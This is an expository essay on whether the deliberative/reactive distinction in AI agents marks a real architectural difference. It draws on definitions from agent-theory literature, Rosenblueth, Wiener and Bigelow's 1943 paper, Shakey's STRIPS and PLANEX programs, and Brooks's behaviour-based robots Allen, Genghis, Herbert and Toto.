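# Deliberative and Reactive Agents: Whether Prediction Makes an Architectural Difference

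## What the distinction says

Research on artificial intelligence has distinguished deliberative agents from reactive ones for decades. Deliberative agents predict what will happen and act on the prediction. Reactive agents respond to the present situation, or to a change in it, without working out consequences at that moment. For example, a householder who turns the heating on in the afternoon because they expect a cold night is acting on a prediction, whereas a thermostat turns it on once the room has become cold.

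This may be less than a difference in construction, which is how writers on the subject mostly treat it. The householder could also fit a timer that switches the heating on at four every afternoon. The timer does not predict or sense anything, yet the house warms up before the cold arrives because a person did the predicting when they set it. Someone watching only the radiator could not tell the timer from the householder.

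### The vocabulary

No definition of *agent* is generally accepted. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) adopts the broadest one in common use, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which counts as an agent anything that one can describe as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them in turn. This includes people, animals, robots and programs. Michael Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent more narrowly as a computer system that is situated in some environment and acts there autonomously to meet its design objectives. A thermostat meets both definitions and is Wooldridge's simplest example.

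Wooldridge describes an *architecture* as a map of an agent's data structures, the operations on them, and the flow of control between them. A discussion of prediction also needs the definition to include timing, so an architecture here means an agent's parts, their connections, and what each part does when the agent chooses an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or for each history of situations. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is not.

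A *world model* is information that can be used to predict the next state from the present state and an action. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) separates this meaning from another that roboticists often use, a stored record of where things are now, which perception keeps up to date. A floor plan with the robot's position marked on it is a world model in the roboticists' sense. It becomes one in the predictive sense when the robot also has some way to predict where it will be after driving forward one metre.

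A *prediction* is an internal state that represents how things will be later, and that the agent uses as a representation of the future. A thermostat's "too cold" signal correlates very well with the temperature ten minutes from now, but it isn't a prediction, because the mechanism uses it only as a report on the present. An *evaluation* is an internal quantity that ranks states or actions by how good they are. An agent can have either one without the other. A weather program makes predictions but doesn't rank them. If a game program stores a score for every position, it can rank positions without predicting any particular move. *Lookahead* combines prediction and evaluation by predicting the results of candidate actions and comparing those results before acting.

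Some stored scores are hard to place on either side of the distinction. If a score has been learned from the reward that usually follows an action, it both ranks the action and predicts that reward. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, classify such scores as a form of explicit anticipation called payoff anticipation. They distinguish this from the anticipation of future states, which is useful because a score can predict how much reward will come without carrying any information about what the reward will be or how the agent will get there.

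*Inference* is the hardest of these words to define. As a working definition, it means combining stored items step by step, at the moment of choice, to reach a conclusion that was not already stored. A program infers that a pump will stop if it derives this from "valve 221 is open", "an open valve lowers the pressure in the tank" and "low pressure stops the pump". A program that reads the same prediction from the single stored entry "valve 221 open: pump will stop" does not infer it. The boundary is not sharp, since applying one rule to one observation could be called a very short inference, but the clear cases chain several items together.

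Engineers also use "inference" much more loosely. Molina's account covers both automated deduction and the forward pass of a neural network. In that sense, almost any agent that contains a model infers all the time and could hardly predict without inferring.

### The interaction criterion and the cognitive criterion

Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic propose seven separate ways of classifying agents, including by mobility, autonomy and learning. Another of the seven, the interaction criterion, divides agents by how they relate to their environment. Deliberative (or "proactive") agents "try to anticipate what is going to happen in their environment" and organise their activity around these predictions. Reactive agents react to changes in their environment. Inactive agents, such as the heating timer, do the same thing whatever happens around them.

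*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024), published fifteen years later and after Burgin's death, revises the classification. It keeps the same three classes, but deliberative agents now "anticipate" what is going to happen, rather than "try to anticipate" it. The article gives no reason for the change, which may be only stylistic. Read strictly, though, the new wording requires the anticipation to succeed, so an agent whose forecasts always fail would no longer count as deliberative. The older wording is better for any question about how an agent is built, because a machine that computes bad forecasts and acts on them has the same parts as one that computes good forecasts.

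The same two articles also classify agents by another criterion, cognition. They list five types: reflex agents, which respond to a stimulus; model-based agents, which have a model of their environment; and inference-based, predictive and evaluation-based agents, which use inference, prediction and evaluation respectively in their activity. The articles add, in one line under the list, that prediction and evaluation do not necessarily involve inference.

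Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic give no example for the remark, and neither article defines inference. The closest they come is a summary of Stefano Mizzaro's classification, in which "reasoning agents" derive new items of knowledge from the items they already have. That matches the working definition above fairly well, and on that reading the remark is plainly right about simple cases such as the one-entry valve table. But it fits poorly with the rest of their scheme, which treats the five sorts of agent as levels. Reflex agents need no memory, so a decision table can represent them. All the others need memory, and from the third level up they also need an increasingly powerful processor. Inference is the third level and prediction the fourth. If an agent can predict without inferring, the levels are not cumulative, and a predictive agent could be a simpler machine than an inferring one.

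Prediction appears twice in the scheme, in the deliberative class under interaction and in the predictive class under cognition. The articles do not explain how the two classes relate, but the classes need not coincide. Butz and colleagues describe systems that predict their own sensory input to clean up noisy measurements or to notice surprises. A robot could do that and still steer by fixed rules, using prediction without organising its activity around what it expects to happen.

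### The older definition, by symbols

The word *deliberative* originally referred to symbolic reasoning rather than anticipation. In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) tentatively trace it to Michael Genesereth's "deliberate agent", the name of a particular symbolic design. Their definitions of deliberative and reactive architectures do not mention the future. They define a deliberative architecture as one that contains an explicitly represented, symbolic model of the world and makes decisions by logical, or at least pseudo-logical, reasoning over those symbols. A reactive architecture has no central symbolic world model and does no complex symbolic reasoning.

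Wooldridge's chapter describes a small program that illustrates the difference between the two definitions. The agent's internal state is a database of logical formulae, such as one stating the temperature of a reactor. The agent goes through its possible actions in turn and tries to prove, from the database and its deduction rules, the formula that means "do this action". It performs the first action for which a proof succeeds. If no proof succeeds, it goes through the list again and picks an action that its rules do not forbid. The agent is deliberative by the 1995 definition because it represents everything symbolically and makes every choice by inference. But if its rules have the form "when the reactor is above 300 degrees, open the valve", it is reactive by the interaction criterion, because it never considers what opening the valve will do.

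Molina calls the selection of actions deliberative when an agent represents its goals explicitly, generates courses of action by predicting their effects, and picks the best by some criterion. This definition doesn't require symbols, so a neural network that simulated the effects of its actions could qualify. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) likewise defines deliberative agents by their use of explicit models together with search or planning. It gives symbolic planners as one example and classes learned policies as reactive, along with hand-written rules. Other writers merge the predictive and symbolic definitions without comment. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes deliberative agents as predicting the consequences of actions, and in the next sentence describes the same agents using Wooldridge's symbolic model.

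Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic offer "proactive" as a synonym, but for Wooldridge and Jennings, pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal, while reactivity means responding in good time to changes. These are properties rather than kinds of agent, and Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency requires an agent to have both. Wooldridge gives the example of ordinary computer procedures. A procedure has a condition under which it will work and a result that it brings about, so running one is already goal-directed behaviour. Such behaviour is easy to build, but the procedure assumes that its environment won't change while it runs. Purely responsive systems are easy to build as well. Wooldridge thinks balancing the two is hard, and he considered the problem essentially unsolved when he wrote. He compares the failures to a manager who stays with a doomed project and one who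 keeps switching projects and never finishes one.

Initiative does not require foresight either. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats reactive and proactive behaviour as complementary modules that one agent needs. The reactive module responds to the outside world, and the proactive module looks after the agent's own condition and anticipates operational problems. But a robot can look after its own condition without anticipating anything. If it drives to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20%, it takes the initiative by following a rule as simple as the thermostat's.

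The literature uses at least three marks of the deliberative agent: anticipation, symbolic reasoning and initiative. An agent can have any one without the others. The three classes of the interaction criterion also overlap. A navigation program that recomputes the route when a road closes reacts to the change by predicting. A program that works out a whole course of action from a forecast and then carries it out without further observation is deliberative while it computes but inactive while it acts.

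Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, still list deliberative, reactive and hybrid as the common kinds of agent architecture, drawing largely on Wooldridge and Jennings. A hybrid agent combines a planning part with a fast responding part. Their third kind is therefore a mixture of the other two, whereas Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic's third kind is an agent that ignores its surroundings. Lassiter and Bent classify agents by their parts, while the interaction criterion classifies them by how they deal with the world.

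### A forerunner from 1943

The idea of classifying systems by how they interact with the world is much older than the interaction criterion. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify behaviour in a way that would apply equally to machines and living things. They consider only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. They deliberately leave the object's structure to a separate kind of inquiry, which they call functional analysis.

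Their classification is a series of two-way divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if it does not, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, however orderly its movement, because it moves toward no final state. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly has no feedback, since it is over before a correction could reach the muscles.

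Behaviour with feedback then divides into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be rather than where it is. Predictions also differ in order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

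Prediction here is a refinement of reaction, not its opposite. A cat and an amoeba both respond continuously to signals from what they pursue, but they aim their responses at different things. By the interaction criterion, the cat would be both deliberative and reactive.

Although Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude structure from their account, they acknowledge that it limits predictive behaviour. Such behaviour needs information about time as well as space, so it depends on the senses. They argue that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can get only the location from smell, not the time. Prediction also depends on internal organisation. A machine that is to trail a moving light predictively needs a photoelectric cell and also "the structure adequate for interpreting the luminous input", and they think the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably rules out prediction of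 the third or fourth order. This gives limited support to the view that prediction is a matter of architecture, since it shows that some structures are too poor for some predictive behaviour. It does not establish that all predictive behaviour comes from the same structure, or that the structure must contain a separate part that holds the forecast.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin attribute to the 1943 paper a sentence about a gradient from purely reactive processes up to memory, anticipation and self-modelling, but that sentence is not in it. The paper uses either/or divisions, and it grades anticipation only by the order of prediction.

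### Policies with and without memory

Some notation helps to show how much behaviour can reveal. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent. A policy without memory is a map

π: S → A

which gives an action for each present state. A general policy is a map

π: S* → A

where S* is the set of finite sequences of states, so that the action may depend on the whole history so far. Wooldridge calls an agent of the memoryless kind "purely reactive" and one of the general kind a "standard agent". Every memoryless policy has an equivalent general one, which ignores all but the last state. The reverse fails. A gate that opens at the second coin must respond differently to two identical coins.

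Agents usually keep a running internal state rather than a full record of the past. Wooldridge describes them by two functions, one that updates the state with each new percept and one that picks an action from the state. He points out that such agents are no more powerful than standard agents, because starting from the initial state and applying the update to each percept in turn again gives a map from histories to actions. He calls two agents behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible histories in every environment.

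Neither map shows whether the agent predicts. Suppose a heating controller reads the room and outside temperatures to the nearest degree and has a crude world model. In the model, the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside every hour, and heating adds three degrees an hour. The target is 20 degrees, the room is at 20, and it is −5 outside. The controller computes that in an hour the room will be at 17.5 with the heating off and 20.5 with it on, so it turns the heating on. A thermostat set to 20 would have left it off. The controller predicts, evaluates and compares, so it is deliberative by any definition based on anticipation. But it keeps no memory between choices, so its policy is a map from S to A, and it is purely reactive by Wooldridge's formal definition.

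An engineer could run the controller once for every pair of whole-degree readings, with the room between 10 and 25 degrees and the outside air between −20 and 30, and record the results in a table of 816 entries. A device that looks up its actions in this table would behave exactly like the controller within that range, yet it contains no forecast. If the policy depended on the last two pairs of readings, the table would need 665,856 entries, and for the last three about 543 million. For most interesting problems the table would be too large to store, which is a practical limit on the equivalence, not a logical one.

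The equivalence also assumes a fixed goal. If the owner decides that 16 degrees is enough, the controller needs only one new number, and its next comparison selects 17.5 over 20.5 instead of the reverse. The table still gives the actions for a target of 20 degrees until someone recomputes it. A policy can include the goal by mapping histories and goals to actions. With a separate column for each of sixteen possible targets, the table would have 13,056 entries and would handle changes only among those targets.

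### Three claims and four questions

People who say that deliberative and reactive agents differ may mean that they behave differently, that they contain different parts, or that they do the same work at different times. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't settle the others.

The claim about behaviour holds for the controller and the thermostat, but it holds for the controller and its table only once the goal changes. Behaviour also includes how long a choice takes, which the maps leave out. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* lists delay as a typical weakness of deliberative designs, along with mismatch between model and world, so a slow response may reveal that an agent plans.

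The architectural claim is about an agent's parts, and behaviour is weak evidence for it. Butz and colleagues use the term *implicit* anticipation for cases where a reactive control program is so well designed that the system appears to foresee consequences it has no explicit knowledge of. Molina similarly observes that reactive agents can look rational from outside. To establish that an agent contains a prediction, someone has to look inside it or find a circumstance in which the predicting and non-predicting designs behave differently.

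According to the timing claim, the table and the controller rest on the same lookahead and differ only in whether it was done at the engineer's desk or in the living room. Butz and colleagues raise the matter for learning systems, which can rehearse events internally in spare moments and store what they learn. They remark that observers often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent simulated the future beforehand or is doing so as it chooses. If timing were the only difference, "deliberative" and "reactive" would describe only when the lookahead is done. The change from 20 degrees to 16 is a reason to doubt this, since work that is finished and stored does not respond to new information as work still in progress does.

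Four questions keep the claims apart, and one can put them to a robot, a program, an animal or a trained network alike.

1. Does anything inside the agent stand for the future? A correlation with later events is not enough; the agent has to use the state as a forecast.
2. Does the agent rank its options? It may do so by comparing predicted outcomes, by reading off stored values, or not at all.
3. Does the agent compute these things at the moment of choice, or did the agent, its designer or its evolutionary history do the work earlier?
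4. What happens when the goal or the world changes and the agent has had no new practice? Experimenters can test this directly, by altering what an outcome is worth, or where an action leads, and recording whether behaviour adjusts before any relearning. That is a revaluation test.

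## Shakey and Brooks's robots: the two standard examples

The standard example of a deliberative agent is Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972. The standard reactive agents are the robots that Rodney Brooks and his students began building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s, largely in opposition to Shakey's approach. Neither label fits perfectly, because Shakey also reacted a good deal and one of the robots from Brooks's laboratory planned routes.

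### How Shakey planned

Shakey was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator. It carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors, and a computer controlled it by radio. It could push large boxes from room to room but could not pick anything up. Fikes and Nilsson recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that the name came from the camera shaking when the robot moved.

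Shakey's programs shared a model of its surroundings, written as formulae of predicate logic. One formula recorded which room the robot was in, for example, and others recorded which rooms each door joined. Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, lists the 170 formulae that one set of experiments started with, a large number by the standards of earlier automatic problem-solvers.

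The planning program, STRIPS, worked on this model. For each routine that could move the robot, the programmers wrote an *operator*, which is a description of what the action requires and what it changes. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the operator PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2), in which the robot pushes object b through door d from room r1 into room r2:

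- Preconditions: b and the robot are both in r1, and d connects r1 with r2.
- Delete list: any statement of which room the robot is in, and any statement of which room b is in.
- Add list: the robot is in r2, and b is in r2.

To predict the effect of a push, STRIPS checks that the preconditions follow from the model, removes the statements on the delete list and adds those on the add list. Another operator, GOTHRU(d, r1, r2), moves the robot without a box through a door.

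Suppose the robot is in room R1 and its task is to get a box into R1. The only box, BOX1, is in R2, which door D1 connects to R1. STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that the goal already holds, and fails. The proof would succeed if the model included the statement that BOX1 is in R1, and PUSHTHRU has a statement of that form on its add list. So STRIPS makes the preconditions for pushing BOX1 into R1 its new goal: the robot and the box must be in the same room, and a door must lead from there to R1. This proof fails too, because the robot isn't in R2 with the box. GOTHRU could move the robot there, and its preconditions hold because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2.

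STRIPS then applies GOTHRU to the model, which gives a second model with the robot in R2. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU follow from this second model, so STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU and gets a third, with the robot and the box both in R1. The goal follows from the third model. The plan, which STRIPS finishes before the robot moves, is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

The second and third models are predictions by any standard. They represent states of the rooms that do not exist yet, and STRIPS uses them that way when it checks whether the next action will be possible. STRIPS also infers them from the first model and the operators. Shakey's evaluation was much cruder. STRIPS checked only whether a predicted state satisfied the goal, and it stopped at the first plan that worked. As Fikes and Nilsson explain in *STRIPS* (1971), it also scored the unfinished branches of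 its search by such things as the number of goals still open, but it used those scores only to decide where to search next, not to compare how good the outcomes were.

### A world in which only the robot acts

A planner must also keep track of what an action leaves unchanged, which is most things. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, also at SRI, needed explicit axioms for this. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program of that name was finished, gives the example of an axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Green's planner might have to prove, after every move in a plan, that a particular box was still in its place. Researchers call the difficulty of specifying what an action does not affect the *frame problem*. The STRIPS program avoided most of this work by assuming that an action changes only what its operator lists.

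Besides that assumption about the robot's own actions, STRIPS assumed that nothing else changes the world. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson list this among the program's extreme limitations, along with the assumptions that actions happen one at a time and take effectively no time.

Shakey predicted the effects of its own actions but not changes that happened independently of them. It partly fits the interaction criterion, since the arrival of a box in another room is an event in the environment. But if someone had been walking down the corridor toward the robot, every model STRIPS produced would have placed that person where the camera last recorded them. The householder who heats the house before a cold night and the cat that runs to where the mouse will be both anticipate the kind of change that STRIPS left out.

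STRIPS copied every unlisted statement into the next model, so it arguably predicted that the rest of the world would stay the same. It made that prediction every time, whatever the robot observed. Shakey came nearest to forecasting an unplanned change when it kept track of its own position. After every movement, its programs increased an estimate of how far off the recorded position might be. When the estimate passed a set tolerance, the robot photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb and worked out where it was.

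### How PLANEX chose the next action

Plans made on these assumptions often went wrong on a real robot, because the motors and sensors made errors and the model could be wrong from the start. Fikes and colleagues note that many of these problems would disappear if the system replanned from scratch after each action, but they reject this because it would take too much computation. Instead, they had a separate program, PLANEX, carry out the plans.

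PLANEX worked from *kernels*. The kernel for a step contained the facts that had to be true already for the plan to succeed from that step onward, excluding those that the remaining steps would bring about themselves. A *triangle table* stored all of a plan's kernels. It had a column for each action, showing which facts the action added and which of those later steps relied on, and one more column for facts that had to hold from the start. Each kernel was a rectangular block of the table. The blocks overlapped, so PLANEX could search them all without checking any fact twice.

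Before each action, PLANEX looked for the true kernel nearest the goal, beginning with the goal itself. For the plan to fetch BOX1 into R1, the search amounts to this:

| What the model must show, checked from the top | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| BOX1 is in R1 | Stops |
| The robot and BOX1 are in the same room, and a door connects that room with R1 | Pushes BOX1 through the door |
| The robot is in a room next to BOX1's, and a door connects BOX1's room with R1 | Sends the robot into BOX1's room |
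| None of these | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

The conditions do not specify the room where the robot started, because the system generalised each plan before storing it, replacing particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters wherever the plan would still work. If the robot had ended up in a third room, R3, that also adjoins R2, the third row would still apply once the model was updated.

PLANEX made these choices by checking a list of conditions in order and taking the action paired with the first true one, without predicting anything. A thermostat works in much the same way, with only two conditions.

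Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, works through a harder case. The task is to push three boxes together, and STRIPS makes a six-step plan from a model that contains three mistakes. The model has box B1 in the wrong place (it is already next to B2), omits an obstacle, and lists a closed door as open.

The robot sets off for B1 and bumps into the obstacle, so it backs away, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. The conditions for going to B1 are still true, so PLANEX tries the same action again. The robot gets to where B1 should be but touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects B1's position in the model. PLANEX now finds that B1 and B2 are already side by side, skips the step that would have pushed them together, and sends the robot to fetch B3 from the next room. When the robot reaches the closed door, no kernel is true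 any longer, so STRIPS plans again and finds a way round through a third room. Once the robot has brought B3 back, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the last push.

Nilsson describes a plan for a similar experiment, which the team later carried out and filmed. Shakey's task was to block a doorway with a box, and the team put another box in front of a different door on the robot's route. The camera found the new box, and a vision program added it to the model. PLANEX then got the robot to its destination through another room by substituting different rooms and doors into the stored plan, without needing STRIPS.

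The plan can also include the checking, with each step written as a conditional action that tests its own kernel. Fikes and Nilsson mention that Nilsson's later "teleo-reactive" programs work like this. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson 1985) had already proposed turning the tables into a general language for programming robots. "Universal plans", proposed later, take the same idea much further by planning in advance for every situation.

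When an action turned out differently from the prediction, a new plan made from the actual situation might have been shorter than the rest of the old one. PLANEX continued with the old plan on the assumption that replanning takes a lot of computation. Its table was also tied to a particular goal, so rules for getting a box into R1 were little help in clearing a doorway. Shakey could still handle a new goal because it had STRIPS. In the next part of the experiment, the robot had to unblock the door where the team had put the extra box. STRIPS produced a plan without any practice at that task, reusing four steps of the previous plan to get the robot into the right room.

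Shakey's lower levels were even more reactive. Routines such as going to a place or pushing an object were tables of conditions and actions, and the program checked the conditions in order until it found one that was true. One of the project's reports compares these routines to an animal's instincts. The motors also had reflexes. The robot would not move while one of its touch whiskers was touching something, unless a program overrode the reflex. If it rolled into an object that would not budge, it backed off six inches, and no program could override that. Shakey, the textbook deliberative agent, was therefore a hybrid agent, with one planning program on top of several levels that responded to the current situation.

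Unlike a purely reactive controller, PLANEX still responded to the model. A change in the world didn't affect its choice until a bump or a photograph had put that change into the model, a step Brooks wanted to remove.

### Allen, Genghis and Herbert

Most robot designers of the time divided the work into stages: perception, modelling the world, planning, and execution. *New approaches*, Brooks's overview of the alternative, describes building a robot from many modules that each directly generate part of its behaviour. His *subsumption architecture* arranges such modules in layers, each of which runs from sensors to motors and controls a simple activity by itself. The engineers get the lowest layer working on a real robot before adding another on top. The modules are finite state machines, small devices with a few internal states, and they send each other messages along wires. A higher layer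 affects a lower one only through those wires. It can *suppress* a message going into a machine by replacing it with its own, or *inhibit* a message coming out by blocking it.

Allen, the first of these robots, had three layers. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes the lowest layer as avoiding objects, the next as wandering, and the third as exploring distant places.

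The avoiding layer used sonar. One machine stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object that returned it, with nearer objects pushing harder. It added the forces, and if the total was large enough, the robot turned and moved in the direction of the combined force. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then move away.

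The wandering layer chose a new heading at random about every ten seconds. It combined this heading with the force from nearby obstacles and sent the result to the motors in place of the avoiding layer's command. The module that chose the headings needed no information about obstacles, because the layer below already handled them.

The exploring layer looked for a distant open place and steered toward it, suppressing the random headings. Obstacles kept pushing the robot off course, so this layer also measured how far and in what direction the robot had travelled, and corrected the heading accordingly.

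Allen's sonar machines, like the thermostat, used their readings only as information about the present, though a spectator who watched Allen turn away before hitting things might well have said that it saw collisions coming. The exploring layer is a more interesting case because it held a target that the robot had not yet reached, but it did not estimate what would happen on the way. Müller thinks that, in a clear sense, a system like this does not represent its environment, because it does not model the world.

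*A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis, a six-legged robot that could walk over rough terrain and follow a person by infrared. Its controller was a network of 57 finite state machines, many of them identical copies, one for each leg. Each leg had one motor that swung it forward and back and another that raised and lowered it.

No single machine in the network moved the body forward. Whenever a leg was raised, that leg's own machine swung it forward. Another machine added up how far forward or back all six legs were, and if the total was too far forward, it moved all the legs back a little. So as the raised leg swung forward, the legs on the ground pushed backward and moved the body forward. Another machine then lowered the raised leg. The robot then only needed its legs lifted in a sensible order, which a single machine did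 by sending triggers in a fixed pattern.

That fixed pattern did not depend on anything the robot sensed, so the machine that set the rhythm was, by itself, inactive by the interaction criterion, like the heating timer. Other layers adapted the walk to the ground. If a whisker at the front touched an obstacle, the robot lifted its front leg higher on the next step. The whisker reached the obstacle before the leg did, so Genghis behaved as if it had anticipated the obstacle, although nothing inside it represented the next step. Butz and colleagues would call this implicit anticipation, because the foresight was in the design. Genghis also made hardly any lasting commitments. A machine that took over a wire kept control of it for two clock ticks, less than a tenth of a second, unless it sent its message again.

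Herbert, programmed by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, collected empty drink cans from offices. It kept internal state for a few seconds at most, and the modules that generated its behaviour sent each other no messages. They coordinated through the robot's effects on the world. The module that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when anything interrupted a beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the robot took it and carried on as if it had found the can itself.

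PLANEX could also take advantage of luck, as it did when it found B1 already next to B2, by checking facts that STRIPS had worked out in advance. Herbert stored no record of what each action was for, which made it about as close to a memoryless policy as a working robot can get.

### The world as its own best model

Brooks summed up his case in the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't have to maintain a copy. Fikes's three-box scenario is good evidence for this, because every setback in it came from a false statement in the model. Each time, the robot found the mistake by running into something or taking a picture.

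Brooks also argued from evolution in *Intelligence without reason*. He wrote that human-level intelligence did not appear suddenly and that much of what it was built on is present in other animals today. Studying that substrate may therefore reveal how higher-level thought has to be organised. He also complained that researchers skipped the hard part by designing planners for neat formal descriptions and assuming that the senses would somehow provide them. Shakey's builders openly said that they had helped their robot by painting its blocks in uniform colours, choosing floor tiles without detectable markings, and lighting the laboratory in a way that practically eliminated shadows.

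*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, agrees that complete agents should be studied in real environments but argues that they need not be robots. It proposes using operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model" also applies there, since a program can look up which files exist instead of remembering them.

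The slogan covers only the present. Sensing the world can replace a record of where things are now, at least within range of the sensors, but not a model that predicts what will happen. Before pushing a box, a robot can't sense where it will end up. The robot can push it and see, and Herbert did something like this all the time, but trial and error is a poor method when a mistake is damaging or irreversible. To argue this point against Brooks, critics later cited a theorem that connects success at many different goals with having a predictive model.

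### How far a robot can go without concepts

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in his 1991 article "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?". According to Kirsh, Brooks considered 97% of behaviour free of representation. Kirsh concedes that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning if the creature's senses pick out the features that matter for its task. But he objects to the idea that more of the same would lead to human abilities. He argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that others become much easier with them.

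Several of his examples involve prediction. Dealing with other agents often means working out what they will do, and taking precautions means responding to a danger that the senses cannot detect yet. Other examples involve using knowledge that doesn't come from the present situation, such as following a new recipe, taking advice, or adapting a method that worked somewhere else. Adding layers to Allen would make it better at responding to what its sonar picks up, but wouldn't obviously lead to a robot that takes precautions such as carrying an umbrella.

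Brooks generally answered critics by saying that they had misread him. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its main title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes him as saying there can be "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes in which each object in the world has its own symbol, tracked over time. He thought that only experiments with real robots would settle how far his approach could go.

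This answers the charge that Brooks had banned all representation, but it removes much of the contrast with Shakey, whose model was also partial because it left out whatever the programmers had not thought to include. If partial models are allowed, the disagreement is about what kind of model a robot should have and where in the robot it should be. Kirsh's examples remain unexplained either way. Allowing partial models doesn't show that a robot built in Brooks's style can take precautions, though an experiment could.

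### Toto, which planned routes

In one such experiment, from Brooks's own laboratory, Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that learned its way around a building. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes Toto's three layers. The lowest layer used reflex-like rules to keep the robot moving along the edges of things. The middle layer detected landmarks from the way the robot was moving. For instance, a long stretch of travel with something close on one side could indicate a wall. The top layer built a map.

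Each landmark in the map was a small process connected to the processes for neighbouring landmarks, rather than an entry in a data structure that a planner consulted. All the processes compared their landmarks with the incoming sensor readings at the same time, so the robot took no longer to work out where it was as the map grew.

Toto found routes by *spreading activation*. The goal landmark sends a signal to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs, and the signal adds up the distance along each route. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and has to get to D, which is 4 metres away through B and 9 through C. The signal from D reaches A by both routes, and Toto heads for B because that route has the smaller total. If it finds the way through B blocked, it updates the map and follows the signal through C. Each choice takes the robot only as far as the next landmark, and the low-level rules steer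 it on the way. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, a chapter on Toto, reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office.

Toto does not deliberate by Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition, because it has no central symbolic model and doesn't reason in logic. Judged by how it chooses a route, though, it does deliberate, because it seems to do everything that lookahead requires. Its map records which landmark comes next if the robot goes a given way, so the map is a world model in the predictive sense. The signals rank the alternatives by distance. Toto computes the totals when it needs them by adding stored lengths one after another, which meets the working definition of inference.

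Toto uses its map to compute the number attached to the signal that arrives at A, and it computes that number afresh for whichever landmark is the goal. A sceptic could fairly say that the number might be closer to a payoff prediction than to a picture of a future state, and that nothing in Toto simulates the robot driving down a corridor. But Toto could find the shortest known path to any landmark it had already mapped, including ones it had never had as a goal, whereas a table of stored scores for getting to D would be no use to a robot that had to go to B. Toto therefore behaves like an agent that plans on the revaluation test. Like Shakey, it can't predict who will be standing in a corridor, because its map records only where the corridor leads.

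Toto meets part of Kirsh's challenge, because it can act sensibly toward a goal far outside the range of its sonar. But it does this by searching a map, which is roughly what a defender of Shakey would have recommended. The novelty is that the map and the search are spread over many small processes that also help control the robot. This architectural difference from Shakey is important for speed, but it doesn't separate agents that predict from agents that don't.

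### Absent and abstract things

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, turned Kirsh's kind of worry into a general test. Robots such as Allen and Herbert succeed at tasks where what matters is in front of their sensors. Clark and Toribio call a problem *representation-hungry* if it concerns something absent or abstract, because the information reaching the senses seems insufficient to guide behaviour. A place round the corner is absent, while ownership is abstract, since one person's belongings in an office need not share any feature that a sensor could detect. The future is always absent, so every task that requires real anticipation is representation-hungry by this standard.

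Toto fits Clark and Toribio's argument rather well, since it came from the laboratory most associated with doing without representation, yet got a map when it had to travel to places it couldn't sense. But they do not conclude that Brooks was simply wrong. They think the sceptics claimed more than the evidence supported, but that the challenge was useful because it forces people to give up a simple division between systems that represent and systems that don't. They propose a continuum with many degrees and types of representation. Herbert would be near one end and Shakey near the other, with Toto somewhere between.

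Defenders of representation-free theories reply that nobody has shown such theories to be limited in principle. They hold that a thing's absence does not imply that the agent must contain something that stands for it. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, looks for a better response because attempts so far to meet the challenge have not convinced those who believe in representations.

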